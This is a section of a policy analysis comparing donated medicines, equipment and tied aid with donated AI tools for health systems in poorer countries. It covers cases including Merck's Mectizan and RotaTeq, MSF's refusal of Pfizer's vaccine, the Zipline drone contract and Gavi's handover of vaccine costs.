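Some programmes are said to cost the recipient nothing. One, GIPAP, gives a cancer drug to patients through local clinicians and a charity. *Benefits of global partnerships to facilitate access to medicines in developing countries* reports that the programme uses existing clinics at no extra cost to the health system. That can only be true if the clinicians had time to spare, which is more plausible for a small number of cancer patients than for a campaign that has to reach every village.

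The highest costs have come from unplanned donations. After the 2004 tsunami, donors sent more than 4,000 tonnes of medicines to the Indonesian region of Aceh. About 600 tonnes had expired or were about to, and destroying them cost an estimated €2.4 million (Sukkar, 2009, *The cost of donated drugs*). A WHO review of donations between 1998 and 2008 judged only 56% of them appropriate. Tzeneva (2014) notes in *Targeted Drug Donations*, a legal analysis that defends planned programmes, that most improper donations respond to emergencies. The costs in Aceh are therefore a poor guide to those of an AI tool that a ministry has discussed with the donor for months.

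### What the donor's taxpayers pay

A company's donation also costs its home country tax revenue. Alain Guilloux and Suerie Moon estimated that cost in *Hidden Price Tags* (2001), a working paper that compared disease-specific drug donations with other ways of supplying medicines to poor countries.

American tax law lets a company deduct more than it spent on making a donated drug. The deduction is either twice the production cost, or the production cost plus half the difference between that cost and the American selling price, whichever is less. Suppose a tablet costs 20 cents to make and sells for $1 in the United States. The first formula gives 40 cents and the second gives 60 cents, so the company deducts 40 cents. When the corporate tax rate was 35%, this deduction saved the company 14 cents in tax, or 70% of what the tablet cost to make.

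According to Tzeneva, Guilloux and Moon calculated that taxpayers bore 10.5% to 21% of the drug's US market price. That range implies production costs of 15% to 30% of the price.

The production cost in the tax calculation is an average that includes fixed costs such as the factory's. If the factory is already running, making an extra tablet might cost only 10 cents, less than the 14 cents of tax saved. Guilloux and Moon concluded that the tax break nearly always exceeded the cost of the additional supplies, so companies stood to gain more by donating a drug than by cutting its price. They also found that donations cost the donor country more than four times as much as other ways of improving access. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières cites both findings in its donation policy (MSF (2018)).

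The fourfold figure depends heavily on what the alternative costs. For the figure to hold across the 10.5% to 21% range, the alternative must cost less than roughly 3% to 5% of the American price. Bulk purchases of an old drug that several companies make can be that cheap, but a new drug with one maker rarely is. In *Pricing of drugs and donations*, Perez-Casas, Herranz and Ford (2001) argued for creating such alternatives through competition from generic drugs, lower prices for poorer countries, pooled buying and local production.

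There are good reasons to doubt that companies routinely profit from donating. Tzeneva notes that the law capped a company's charitable deductions at 10% of its taxable income, so large firms were unlikely to get the full benefit, and argues that companies would donate far more if it were profitable. GSK donated more than 2.6 billion treatments between 2000 and 2010 without any tax break. The American corporate tax rate has since fallen to 21%, which reduces the largest possible tax saving from 70% of production cost to 42%.

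Research has advanced little since *Hidden Price Tags*. Erickson (2018), in a review that Moon edited, called the literature on drug donations thin and listed companies' tax benefits among the subjects that need better understanding. *Hidden Price Tags* is best read as an estimate for American taxes and drug prices around 2000. Its method would still be useful for studying donated AI, because it adds up what a gift costs everyone and compares the total with the cost of buying the product.

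WHO's 2010 guidelines warn that a donation may also delay the arrival of cheaper alternatives, which the country will need once the donation ends. A generic manufacturer has little reason to register a drug in a country where patients already get it free.

### The donation that lasted

Merck's donation of ivermectin (Mectizan) for river blindness is the strongest case for accepting free medicines. A parasitic worm causes the disease, which leads to severe skin problems and loss of sight. In 1987 Merck promised to give the drug to everyone who needed it for as long as they needed it.

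The programme has since supplied 5 billion treatments, according to Devex's *Why drug donation programs are a lifeline for NTD elimination efforts*. About 47 million people in 13 countries no longer need treatment for river blindness, and Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala and Mexico have eliminated the disease. These figures come from Merck's own foundation, though it would be hard to exaggerate a claim that a whole country has eliminated a disease.

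The exact value of Merck's donation is unknown. *Economic evaluations of onchocerciasis interventions* values the first 2.7 billion treatments at between $4 billion and $11 billion, depending on the assumed price per treatment. Merck does not publish its manufacturing costs, and other suppliers might have sold the drug for less.

Several features help explain why Merck's Mectizan donation programme survived. Merck tied its promise to patients' need and set no end date. The separate Mectizan Donation Program runs the donation, so the programme does not depend on one department of the company. Merck is still responsible for the drug's side effects, and regulators can investigate it. The drug is distributed through whole communities, and the distribution network became the start of a health service in places that had none.

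The disease mattered too. The people at risk could not have paid for the drug, so Merck was giving up few sales. And a campaign that stops transmission is eventually no longer needed. Few AI tools will have that advantage, because nurses will still need advice about treatment guidelines after the donor leaves.

Mectizan is not typical, but other donation programmes have also run for many years. *Assessment of the scope and practice of evaluation among medical donation programs* surveyed companies and charities about 34 programmes and found that 44% had run for more than a decade. Respondents chose which programmes to describe, often the largest or longest-running, and 33 of the 34 were still going, so the survey provides little evidence about programmes that stopped.

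### A free vaccine that MSF refused

In October 2016 MSF turned down Pfizer's offer of at least 1 million donated doses of its pneumonia vaccine, with 100,000 available immediately, according to FiercePharma's *Here's why MSF turned away Pfizer's offer*. At three doses each, the full offer would have covered about 330,000 children.

In *There is no such thing as “free” vaccines*, Jason Cone, who ran MSF's American branch, gave the reasons. Pfizer and GSK were the only makers of the vaccine and had earned $36 billion from it since 2009. Donations often came with limits on which patients and places could benefit, and gave new manufacturers less reason to enter the market. They also helped companies defend high prices for everyone else, including middle-income countries such as Jordan and the Philippines, which would get nothing from the gift. A donor could also stop at any time. Cone pointed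 to Uganda, which had a nationwide shortage of the antifungal drug Diflucan even though Pfizer had promised to donate it.

Pfizer said it strongly disagreed with MSF's policy, that donations were crucial in humanitarian crises, and that its offer of free doses and continued supply still stood (Fortune, 2016). The objection is serious because lower prices in the future do not help a child who catches pneumonia this year. MSF had accepted a one-time donation from both companies in 2014 for that reason.

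The refusal was easier to defend because MSF could buy the vaccine elsewhere. A month earlier, GSK had agreed to sell its version of the vaccine to humanitarian organisations for $3.05 a dose, or about $3 million for a million doses. Pfizer cut its price for humanitarian emergencies in November 2016, shortly after the refusal. The refusal may not have caused that cut, since MSF had been campaigning for lower prices for years, and GSK had lowered its price even though MSF accepted its donation in 2014.

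A health ministry would find it harder than MSF did to refuse a donated vaccine, because it has less money, no worldwide publicity campaign, and voters whose children would go without the vaccine. But it can still ask whether a gift would leave other countries paying full price, or leave the ministry itself paying it later.

### A cheap vaccine that Merck withdrew

Merck is also the clearest example of a supplier leaving. In 2011 it agreed to sell its rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, at a discount to Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Rotavirus causes a form of diarrhoea that kills about 200,000 young children a year. Reints (2018) reported in *Merck to Stop Selling Vaccine for Deadly Rotavirus in West Africa* that the company delivered 30 million doses over six years to Burkina Faso, Ivory Coast, Mali, and São Tomé and Príncipe, at about $3.50 each.

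In 2018 Merck told Gavi that it would deliver only two-thirds of the promised doses that year and the next, and none from 2020. Gavi estimated that more than half a million children might miss the vaccine in 2018 and 2019, and more than 2 million in 2020, according to NPR's *Merck Pulls Out Of Agreement To Supply Life-Saving Vaccine* (2018). Merck had just begun to supply the vaccine to China, where observers expected a price of about $40 a dose.

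Merck blamed limited supplies, manufacturing problems and strained packaging capacity. Global Citizen reported that its chief executive, Ken Frazier, denied that the company had pulled out and said that China needed the vaccine too. Shortages and price could both have influenced the decision, because a company that cannot make enough for everyone has a strong financial reason to supply the customer paying ten times as much.

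Other vaccine makers filled the gap after the news broke, NPR's *It Looked As Though Millions Of Babies Would Miss Out* reported the following year, and the children fared better than Gavi had feared. This was possible because those companies already made a vaccine for the same disease. West African countries had been paying for the doses through Gavi under a long-term agreement, and that still did not guarantee supply. A free trial of an AI tool, with no contract for what follows, would offer even less protection.

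### Equipment that nobody could repair

Medical equipment resembles software more closely than medicine does, because the recipient has to keep it working. Donations make up 80% of the supply of medical devices in some low-income countries, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries*. The figure applies to the most dependent countries, though people often quote it as the average.

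The most careful count of broken equipment combined hospital inventories from 16 countries between 1986 and 2010, covering 112,040 pieces of equipment. In the developing countries, about 38% of the equipment was out of service. The share ranged from less than 1% in Costa Rica to 47% in Venezuela, and from 32% for anaesthesia machines to 47% for X-ray machines. The count did not support the frequent claim by people in the field that most or nearly all equipment in poor countries was broken. In rich countries, less than 1% is out of service, according to WGBH's *Rage Against The Busted Medical Machines* (2016), a doctor's account of hospitals in West Africa.

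The 40% figure comes from inventories of hospital equipment in general, whether donated or bought, although reports such as Time's *Why 40% of Donated Medical Equipment Goes Unused in Poor Countries* present it as a finding about donations. The inventories show that poor hospitals struggle to maintain machines, but not that donated machines break more often than purchased ones. Hospitals may leave some broken machines off their lists, so the true share could be higher.

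The inventories pointed to three main causes of failure.

| Cause | What went wrong in practice |
|---|---|
| Training | Staff did not know how to use the machines, and many repair technicians had no formal training |
| Management | Hospitals rarely did regular maintenance, and users did not always report faults |
| Infrastructure | Hospitals lacked spare parts, supplies, stable electricity or clean water |

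Some equipment was unusable from the start. A hospital in the Gambia received oxygen concentrators, which supply oxygen to patients with breathing problems, but they needed a different voltage from the local supply. Staff spent a long time looking for a solution and did not find one. By contrast, a study of about 3,000 broken devices found that 66% could be returned to service with local materials and less than $50.

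Malkin and Teninty (2014) write in *Medical imaging in the global public health* that maintaining and repairing equipment generally costs more than buying it, so a donated X-ray machine does not necessarily save a hospital money. Free model access would likewise cover the smaller part of the cost of an AI tool like Penda Health's.

Some recipient countries no longer allow shipments of used incubators, X-ray machines or dialysis machines. Engineering World Health, a charity that works with hospitals in poor countries, has stopped sending much of its equipment and trains hospital staff to repair what they have, Scientific American reported. But ending donations altogether would be a poor response, because even if 38% of donated blood pressure monitors failed, a hospital that received 100 would have 62 that worked.

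### What the WHO guidelines ask of donors

WHO published its first guidelines on drug donations in 1996 and revised them in 1999 and 2010. They are advice and have no legal force. They rest on four principles, which apply to software with little change:

- The donation should meet a need that the recipient has expressed, and benefit the recipient as much as possible.
- It should follow the recipient government's policies and administrative rules.
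- The donor and recipient should plan it together.
- If the product is not good enough for the donor's own country, it is not good enough to give away.

Twelve practical recommendations follow from these principles. Among them, a donated medicine should be approved in the recipient country and labeled in a language its health workers understand. It should have at least a year of shelf life left when it arrives. Its declared value should match the local price of a generic version, because import taxes and other charges can rise with the declared value.

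Permaul Flores and colleagues looked for public donation policies and found 38, most of which included all 12 recommendations. Among organisations with a record of donating, they found a policy for only 3 of 20 drug companies, 3 of 15 charities and 1 of 5 donor countries. An earlier review they cite found that most of the 53 donations it examined broke at least some of the guidelines. Permaul Flores and colleagues recommend that WHO add a procedure for recipients to decline a gift, which suggests that refusing one is still difficult.

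### MSF's 19 tests

MSF's 2018 policy is stricter and explicitly covers software used for diagnosis or clinical work. MSF refuses donated medical products from companies, and from non-profits tied to companies, unless it approves an exception. It assesses exceptions against 19 criteria, most of which include several questions.

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Other sources | Whether affordable alternatives exist; whether the gift would drive out competitors; whether negotiations would delay treatment |
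| Patients | Benefit and safety; limits on who may receive the product; whether there is enough of it; how the donor chooses recipients |
| Recipient country | Burden on the health system; whether the country was consulted and wants the product; cost to the country; how the product will reach patients |
| Donor's interests | Data sharing; publicity value; strings attached; whether the gift takes attention away from a lasting solution |
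| After delivery | Safety monitoring and research; what happens when the donation ends |
| MSF itself | Effect on its own work; risks to its reputation and to the people it serves |

Several of these questions apply directly to AI. MSF asks whether the recipient must share data produced by the donor's medical software, and what the ethical risks are. It asks whether there is a system for reporting harm from the product, and whether the company has set aside money for research. It also asks whether a time limit on the donation relates to a public health goal or is arbitrary, and what happens to patients afterwards.

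Under MSF's policy, saving money is not enough to justify an exception. The gift must make a significant difference to patients, and MSF must have no other way to achieve a similar benefit. MSF accepts that a donation may be the best short-term option when no other source exists or every source is too expensive.

MSF also counts a product as a donation if it buys the product for less than it cost to make. That test would be hard to apply to discounted AI, because outsiders do not know what it costs a company to have its AI answer a question. MSF staff could still use a donated AI tool, since they often work in government clinics with supplies that the ministry has accepted from others. The policy calls for careful evaluation when a company donates heavily to such a shared supply.

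### How far the comparison holds

Donated medicine and donated AI have similar costs per patient. In both cases, the company gives away something cheap and others do most of the work of getting it to patients. GSK values its tablet against lymphatic filariasis at 4.5 cents, and delivering the tablets cost 56 cents a treatment. The model behind Penda's assistant cost about 4 cents a patient. The estimated costs of an AI tool in 1,000 clinics, excluding model fees, were 16 to 63 cents a consultation.

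Software does avoid some of the costs of physical gifts. An extra copy costs almost nothing, although a company that runs the model in its own data centre still pays to compute every answer. Software needs no warehouse, has no expiry date, and leaves nothing to burn when the project ends. A ministry can also try an AI tool in ten clinics and then stop, which is harder with a large shipment of medicine.

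Donors can stop providing AI more easily than drugs. When drug shipments end, clinics still have whatever remains on the shelf, and Merck's reduced deliveries gave West Africa more than a year to find another supplier. A clinic that depends on usage credits and a company-hosted model can lose the tool on the day the credits run out. A model that runs on the clinic's own device does not have this problem.

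Unlike a donated medicine, an AI assistant may send its manufacturer the details of every consultation. In exchange for free software, a ministry could hand over data that it would never have given with a medicine, so the data questions in MSF's policy deserve more weight for AI than for drugs.

The biggest difference between donated medicines and donated AI is that an AI tool can change after delivery. Each batch of a medicine has to match the version that regulators approved, and a laboratory can check a sample from the shelf. Medicines can become less effective as parasites develop resistance, but the tablet itself stays the same. A company can replace the model behind an AI tool without changing anything in the clinic. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate when the clinic buys a different X-ray machine or sees different patients.

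Donated equipment is a closer comparison to AI than donated medicines are, because it also needs regular checks and adjustment. A broken X-ray machine usually stops producing images, so the hospital knows it has a problem. But a hospital may not notice that an AI model has become less accurate, because the model keeps giving confident answers.

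## What does tied aid add to the price of a gift?

Governments often give tied aid, which the recipient must spend on goods or services from the donor's country, or from a named supplier there. Recipients tend to pay more as a result, because the supplier faces less competition. A donated medicine restricts choice in a similar way, since the clinic gets the donor's product even if a rival's would suit it better.

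In formal tying, the donor writes the condition into the grant. A country that receives money for ambulances might have to buy them from a manufacturer in the donor's country. In practical tying, firms from anywhere may bid, but the donor's own firms still win. According to the OECD, this can happen when a donor publishes the call for bids only in its own language, or writes technical requirements so narrow that few outsiders can meet them.

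Donors' reports do not capture aid that is tied in practice. In 2016 the United States, Britain and Australia each spent at least 90% of their aid procurement money with firms at home, according to *Development Untied* (2018), a report by Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups. Britain and Australia nevertheless reported all their aid as untied. Some domestic firms will win because they made the best offer, but that is unlikely to explain a share of 90%.

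### Where the figure of 15 to 30% comes from

The OECD says that tying can raise the cost of an aid project by 15 to 30%, and campaigners and researchers widely repeat the figure. Clay, Geddes and colleagues (2008), in *The Developmental Effectiveness of Untied Aid*, traced it to a survey by the economist Jepma, which the OECD published in 1991. Jepma reviewed research from 1960 to 1990, so the studies behind the figure are at least 35 years old. *Problems and Policies of Financing*, a United Nations (UNCTAD) collection, contains some early work of this kind, including an estimate of the excess cost of tied aid to Iran in 1966/67.

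Researchers usually estimate what tying adds by comparing the price paid under tied aid with the price of a similar commercial purchase. If a ministry pays $23,000 for a tied microscope that it could have bought for $20,000, the excess cost is 15%. Researchers also ask people who run aid projects how much cheaper open bidding would have been. One team that did this got answers of 5% to 25%.

Most later price comparisons agree with Jepma, and the mark-up is often above 20%. It can be much higher in individual cases. *Aid-tying and the Real Value of Foreign Assistance* (1991) estimated that eight projects in Sudan cost on average 74% more than they would have at international prices. The projects were financed by loans tied to both a source country and a particular use, and the excess cost was so high that Sudan would have done better to borrow commercially.

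Price comparisons are imperfect because an untied purchase of exactly the same thing is hard to find, and part of the mark-up may have causes other than tying. *The Cost of Aid Tying to Ghana* reports that tied imports cost significantly more than imports bought without aid, but links some of the difference to investment risk in Ghana, which encouraged export financiers to raise prices. Removing the tie might therefore not remove the whole mark-up. Jepma himself called such estimates rough approximations.

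Clay and colleagues consider 15 to 30% a conservative range. It leaves out indirect costs, such as late delivery, unsuitable equipment and higher running costs. They also cite evidence of larger mark-ups on goods with more technology in them, which suggests the mark-up on AI could fall at or above the upper end of the range. All of this research predates today's AI tools.

### What $10 million of tied aid buys

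If tying raises prices by 15%, the recipient needs $1.15 of tied aid to get what $1 would buy on the open market. A $10 million tied gift is then worth $8.7 million at open-market prices, or $7.7 million if tying raises prices by 30%.

| Excess cost | What $10 million of tied aid buys, at open-market prices | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (lowest estimate from project managers) | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |
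| 15% (low end of the OECD range) | $8.7 million | $1.3 million |
| 30% (high end of the OECD range) | $7.7 million | $2.3 million |
| 74% (Sudan projects) | $5.7 million | $4.3 million |

By the OECD's figures, a $10 million tied grant that costs the recipient nothing is still worth at least $7.7 million, so a ministry would be unwise to refuse it because of the mark-up alone. The mark-up matters more when the ministry pays part of the bill. If a tied service costs $10 million a year and the ministry pays half, up to $1.2 million of its $5 million goes on the mark-up. After the handover, the ministry pays the full $10 million, including up to $2.3 million of mark-up, every year until it can change supplier.

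### How much aid is tied, and what changed in 2026

Major donors tied around 20% of their aid in 2023, according to *The EU's Ambition to Tie Its Development Aid Will Undermine Economic Development*, from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Greece tied 95%, and the United States, Japan and South Korea each tied about a third. The center expects the overall share to rise because the European Commission wants its aid to serve European interests more directly and several European governments are moving the same way.

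The OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001) asks members of its donor committee to open their aid to suppliers from almost any country. It covers aid to the least developed countries, other low-income countries and some heavily indebted ones. In 2020, donors formally untied 91.5% of the aid it covered, but about half the value of the contracts awarded in 2019 and 2020 still went to firms from the donor's own country.

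The committee amended the recommendation in 2026 to give more weight to environmental and social standards in purchasing. It also asked donors to help suppliers compete on equal terms and to support development led by local people. The committee called for better reporting and made explicit that humanitarian aid is exempt.

The recommendation exempts stand-alone technical cooperation, such as sending advisers, so a donor government could follow it and still pay its own country's engineers to help a ministry with an AI tool. It is also addressed to governments, so it places no obligation on an AI company that gives away its own product.

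### Which AI offers are tied?

Usage credits are tied in the ordinary sense of the word. They are more restrictive than most tied aid because they can be spent with only one company, whereas an ambulance grant might leave a choice among the donor country's manufacturers. Credits reserved for health projects are also tied to a use, like the loans to Sudan.

| Offer | What the recipient can choose |
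|---|---|
| Foundation cash, such as the grant to Rwanda's AI hub | Any supplier, within the terms of the grant |
| Amazon cloud and AI credits | Amazon's services only |
| Claude credits from Anthropic | Anthropic's models only |
| OpenAI's technology in Horizon 1000 | OpenAI's models, for the part of the gift that is model access |
| US grant for Zipline drone centres | Zipline only |

The big AI partnerships mix several of these forms, so a single announced total may be partly tied and partly untied. This is why the tied share of Horizon 1000 is unknown.

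The cost of tied credits depends on what the recipient could have bought elsewhere. Penda Health's assistant used about 4 cents' worth of model access per patient, so $1 million in credits would cover 25 million patients. If a rival's model did the job equally well for 2 cents, the same service would cost $500,000 on the open market, and the credits would be worth half their face value. The price difference costs the ministry nothing while the credits last, but it starts to matter when the ministry has to pay cash for the model its software already uses.

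The Clinton Health Access Initiative negotiated a new price for X-ray software used in tuberculosis screening that is at least 59% below what programmes had been paying. A ministry negotiating alone with the company that donated its tool would probably get a worse deal.

Donated AI could also be tied in practice. A ministry might hold an open tender at the end of a free trial and require bidders to show that their tools had been used in its clinics for two years. Only the donor's tool would qualify, even though no rule explicitly excluded others.

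### The Zipline contract

Zipline, an American company, delivers blood, vaccines and medicines to clinics with drones that use AI to navigate but do not give medical advice. Its agreement with the US State Department is still a useful guide to how a government might fund an AI company's expansion in Africa, because each recipient government must promise to pay before any American money arrives.

The State Department will pay Zipline up to $150 million over three years to expand in Rwanda, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, according to *State Dept grants $150M to Zipline to triple African drone operations* (Igoe, 2025). After a government signs a contract to expand the service and pay for deliveries, the State Department releases money to build new distribution centres, and the government pays Zipline for using them. The five governments could pay up to $400 million in fees, 73% of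 the combined $550 million. When it announced the deal, Zipline (2025) said the network would serve 15,000 health facilities at full scale, up from 5,000.

Each side has a reason to take part. Zipline receives nothing until a government agrees to pay, so it has little reason to build centres that nobody wants. That government gets a distribution centre without paying to build it, but only if it picks Zipline. The State Department gains customers for an American firm. In a statement reposted in Nsemgh's *US govt gave 150 million to Zipline drone delivery network* (2025), the department describes itself as "committed to expanding markets for American companies".

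#### The case for it

The best argument for this design is that it has an agreed payer from the start, unlike many donated AI tools. The U.S. State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) says that aid charities often promised to hand their work to local governments but made little progress. A government that must commit its own money is also more likely to ask whether it wants the service.

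Zipline's drone delivery service is valuable. Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026) describes a Rwandan woman who nearly bled to death in childbirth at a hospital that had none of her blood type. Two drones delivered matching blood within minutes. Before drones, doctors there sometimes waited hours for blood from the capital. Zipline cites research showing 60% fewer shortages of medicines and vaccines where it operates, though it may have chosen favorable studies.

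The price may be fair too. Zipline runs its African service at cost, Igoe reported, and the head of its Africa business, Caitlin Burton, said that governments would have had to pay more without the grant. As a rough check, suppose that the grant and the governments' payments both reach their maximum and pay for the same service, for a total of $550 million. If tying had inflated that cost by 30%, the top of the OECD range, a rival could provide the service for about $423 million, which is still more than the $400 million the governments would pay. The mark-up would have to exceed 37.5% before they would do better without the grant.

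#### The case against it

That calculation covers only the years of the subsidy. Jeremy Lewin, the American official in charge of foreign aid, said that the five countries would become responsible for maintaining the network and continuing to invest in it. Zipline has not promised to keep charging cost price indefinitely. Burton told Igoe that the company could make money from the network or use that money to lower the cost of public health deliveries, and that it would count either as a win.

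The obligations can also outlast the grant by years. *Côte d'Ivoire Signs Eight-Year Zipline Expansion* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the country approved an eight-year partnership that takes Zipline from one distribution centre to ten. *Zipline inks Côte d'Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery* (Onukwue, 2026) reports that the network is meant to serve a third of the population. The American grant should end in late 2028, and the Ivorian contract would run until about 2034.

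Relying on one supplier becomes riskier as that supplier takes on more of the work. Zipline now manages virtually all of Rwanda's pharmaceutical supplies and deliveries and runs the aircraft, though the government owns the medicines. The American grant is paying for Zipline's third centre there. If Rwanda and Zipline could not agree on a price, Rwanda would have to rebuild its old delivery system quickly or accept Zipline's terms.

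Zipline's main growth is now outside Africa. Launch Base Africa's *Zipline Chases US Scale With Fresh $200M* (2026) describes a company increasingly focused on delivering shopping and restaurant meals in American suburbs. Zipline later raised another $1.5 billion reserved for its American network, while its African operations depend on separate, government-backed financing. Even so, in November 2026 it was preparing to build at least 20 more distribution centres in Africa within two years, according to allAfrica's *Zipline Hires Uber Executive to Lead Expansion Across Africa* (2026).

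### Ghana's unpaid bill

A government may not pay what it has agreed to pay. On 25 November 2025, the day Zipline announced the American grant, Nana Ayew Afriye, the opposition's spokesman on the health committee in Ghana's parliament, said that the government owed the company 175 million cedis, about $16 million. He told parliament that three distribution centres would start closing that day (Arthur-Mensah 2025, *Three Zipline centres to halt operations over alleged government debt*).

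Other reports support the figure, even though it came from an opposition politician with reason to make a government debt sound bad. GhanaWeb reported in *Zipline faces potential closure amid GH¢174 million debt crisis* (2025) that Zipline was in talks to recover more than 174 million cedis in overdue payments for 2025. In March 2026 Launch Base Africa reported that the debt was still unsettled and that Zipline was halting operations at three centres. The areas those centres served have poor roads, and Afriye said that people there relied almost entirely on drones for urgent blood and medicines.

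Afriye also said that the government had set aside only 20 million cedis for Zipline in its 2026 budget, Masem TV reported. That would cover about a ninth of the debt and leave nothing for the new year's deliveries.

When USAID closed that year, Ghana's government relied more on Zipline to keep its medical supply chain running. The aid cuts probably also made the service harder to pay for.

Zipline's announcement does not give the period over which governments would pay the $400 million. If five countries split it evenly over eight years, the length of the Ivorian contract, each would pay $10 million a year. Over three years, each would pay about $27 million a year. By comparison, Ghana fell behind by $16 million in a single year, before any expansion under the grant. Zipline still lists Ghana among the countries where it plans to build.

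Zipline could reduce its service in stages. Three centres closed while others stayed open, so the company kept part of its business and some patients still received deliveries. An AI company that stopped serving a ministry over unpaid fees could cut off every clinic at once.

### Health records as part of the price

Donors can also tie aid to conditions other than purchases. Since late 2025 the United States has replaced much of its health aid with five-year agreements, negotiated country by country, that usually require the recipient to pay a share. By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. Kenya's agreement commits the United States to about $1.6 billion and Kenya to roughly $850 million, about a third of the total.

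The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, found that several agreements include terms on sharing health data and samples of disease-causing organisms. Ghana refused to sign an agreement that would have lasted five years but required 25 years of citizens' health records, according to *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026). Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's data protection authority, said the agreement also covered data models and dashboards and would have given ten American entities access without Ghana's prior approval.

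You et al. write for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in making American aid look bad, but the outline of their account is sound. The Center for Global Development (2026) also reported that Ghana and Zimbabwe withdrew over data and biological samples, that privacy concerns held up Kenya's agreement in court, and that Zambia's talks stalled over access to mining. Kenya's Court of Appeal let implementation resume in May 2026, and a final ruling was due at the end of October.

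These terms could add a cost that no price comparison would show. Decades of organised patient records are valuable to anyone who wants to build medical AI, including companies that may later sell it back to the same ministry. The records' value is hard to compare with other costs because nobody publishes a market price for such data. A ministry also cannot take back data it has already handed over, even if it leaves the supplier when the contract ends.

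It is harder to tell whether any of these agreements also requires countries to buy American products. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) describes secret terms and opaque procurement in the strategy's first year. According to Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements*, the State Department posted the agreements with Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda only briefly in March 2026. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has sued the department for failing to release the agreements and related records (*U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*). The clearest known purchase requirement is therefore the Zipline contract, which is separate from these agreements.

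### Does tying keep aid alive?

Donors have long defended tying aid as necessary for public support. They argue that voters and businesses are more willing to pay for aid that visibly helps their own country, so untying it could shrink already tight budgets. The OECD's *Untying Aid to the Least Developed Countries* (2001) set out this case when donors agreed to untie much of their aid, and the European Commission makes a similar one today.

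By the OECD's figures, a tied grant of $10 million is worth more to the recipient than an untied grant of $7.5 million. Tying leaves a country better off if it leads the donor to give at least 30% more than it otherwise would, and worse off if the donor would have given the same amount without the tie.

Evidence from the 2000s suggests that many donors would have given aid without tying it. By 2006, donors had formally untied 82% of their aid to the least developed countries, and Clay and colleagues found no apparent loss of support for aid. They also found that tying did little for a donor's exports overall, although it could be lucrative for particular firms. In Britain, a scandal over tied funding for the Pergau dam in Malaysia helped persuade the government to untie its aid.

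Those findings come from a period when aid budgets were growing, and they may not hold now. The United States was among the donors that tied the most, and it still cut its aid by more than half in 2025, so tying aid does not guarantee that it will be spared. Yet the Zipline grant was one of the first large American commitments to global health after those cuts. The same administration seems unlikely to have offered the five countries $150 million to spend with any supplier they liked.

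For AI companies, the argument is about cost rather than votes. Credits cost a company little to give, so few companies would replace them with cash of the same value, and banning credits would probably shrink the gifts.

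## What happened when Gavi and other donors handed over the bill?

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, expects the countries it helps to pay a small part of their vaccine costs from the start and eventually the full cost. The Gates Foundation, WHO, the World Bank and UNICEF founded it in 2000 to get newer vaccines to the poorest countries sooner, according to *The World of Immunization*. By 2022, 19 countries had taken over the full cost of their vaccines, but two of them, Angola and Timor-Leste, have since returned to Gavi support.

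### How Gavi's handover works

In 2026, Gavi's threshold for support is a national income of $2,300 per person. Gavi lists 56 countries that can apply for new vaccines this year and sorts them into phases based on their income and how much they already pay.

| Phase | Countries in 2026 | What the government pays |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self-financing | 26 low-income countries, including Rwanda and Malawi | $0.20 a dose for most vaccines |
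| Preparatory transition | 23 countries, including Kenya and Nigeria | A share of the price that rises by 15% a year, up to 80% |
| Accelerated transition | 7 countries, including Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire | A share that rises to 100% over eight years |
| Full self-financing | Countries that have finished | The whole price |

The flat 20 cents gives a poor country little reason to care what a vaccine costs, although it will one day have to pay the full price. Gavi has therefore begun to charge a percentage of the price for two vaccines. Gavi's *Eligibility, Transition and Co-financing, including Catalytic Phase* (2024), a board paper, proposed 4% for the HPV vaccine and 7% for the pneumococcal vaccine. That is about 20 cents for the most expensive version of each, so a government that picks a cheaper version now pays less.

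Once a country rises above the World Bank's low-income line, it spends one more year on the old terms, and then its share of the price grows by 15% a year. If that means 15% of the previous year's share, a country that starts at 10% needs nine years to reach 35%. The final phase, which lasts eight years, begins only when the country pays at least 35% and its income is above the threshold both in the latest year and on average over three years.

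Gavi's *Co-financing Policy* (2026) converts the government's share into a number of doses, which the government has to buy through a purchasing agency. Ministries therefore get years of practice at ordering and budgeting before Gavi's support ends. A country that has not paid by the end of the year is in default, and Gavi will not approve new vaccines for it. If the default lasts more than a year, Gavi stops supporting the unpaid vaccine until the country clears the debt. A government can get a waiver of up to three years during a war or disaster, and smaller increases in its share during a severe fiscal crisis.

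### A vaccine bill of $10 million

Suppose a country's vaccines cost $10 million a year and its government already pays 20%. If the government's share rises to 100% in eight equal yearly steps, each step adds 10 percentage points, or $1 million a year.

| Year | Government's share | Government pays | Gavi pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handover | 20% | $2 million | $8 million |
| 1 | 30% | $3 million | $7 million |
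| 2 | 40% | $4 million | $6 million |
| 3 | 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 4 | 60% | $6 million | $4 million |
| 5 | 70% | $7 million | $3 million |
| 6 | 80% | $8 million | $2 million |
| 7 | 90% | $9 million | $1 million |
| 8 | 100% | $10 million | Nothing |

Over the eight years, the government pays $52 million and Gavi pays $28 million. If Gavi had left all at once, the government would have had to find an extra $8 million in a single budget. Instead, its payment rises by $1 million each year, though it still ends up paying five times what it paid before.

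Gavi's real schedule starts higher, because a country enters the final phase at 35% or more. On a $10 million bill, a country that enters at 35% would pay about $4 million in the first year and about $750,000 more each year after that, until it pays the full amount in the ninth year.

Real bills also grow because countries add vaccines. Côte d'Ivoire paid $197,000 for one vaccine in 2009 and $2.9 million for six vaccination programmes in 2022. Its obligation for 2025 was about $12 million for seven. Nguyen (2025), in *Sustainable finance for immunization and Gavi transition*, projected about $35 million for 2030, when the country should be paying the full cost of nine. The government will still be paying for its eight-year Zipline contract then. Gavi's board paper *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships* (2026) gives 2029 as the last year of support for Côte d'Ivoire, Bangladesh, Djibouti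 and Ghana, which fell $16 million behind with Zipline.

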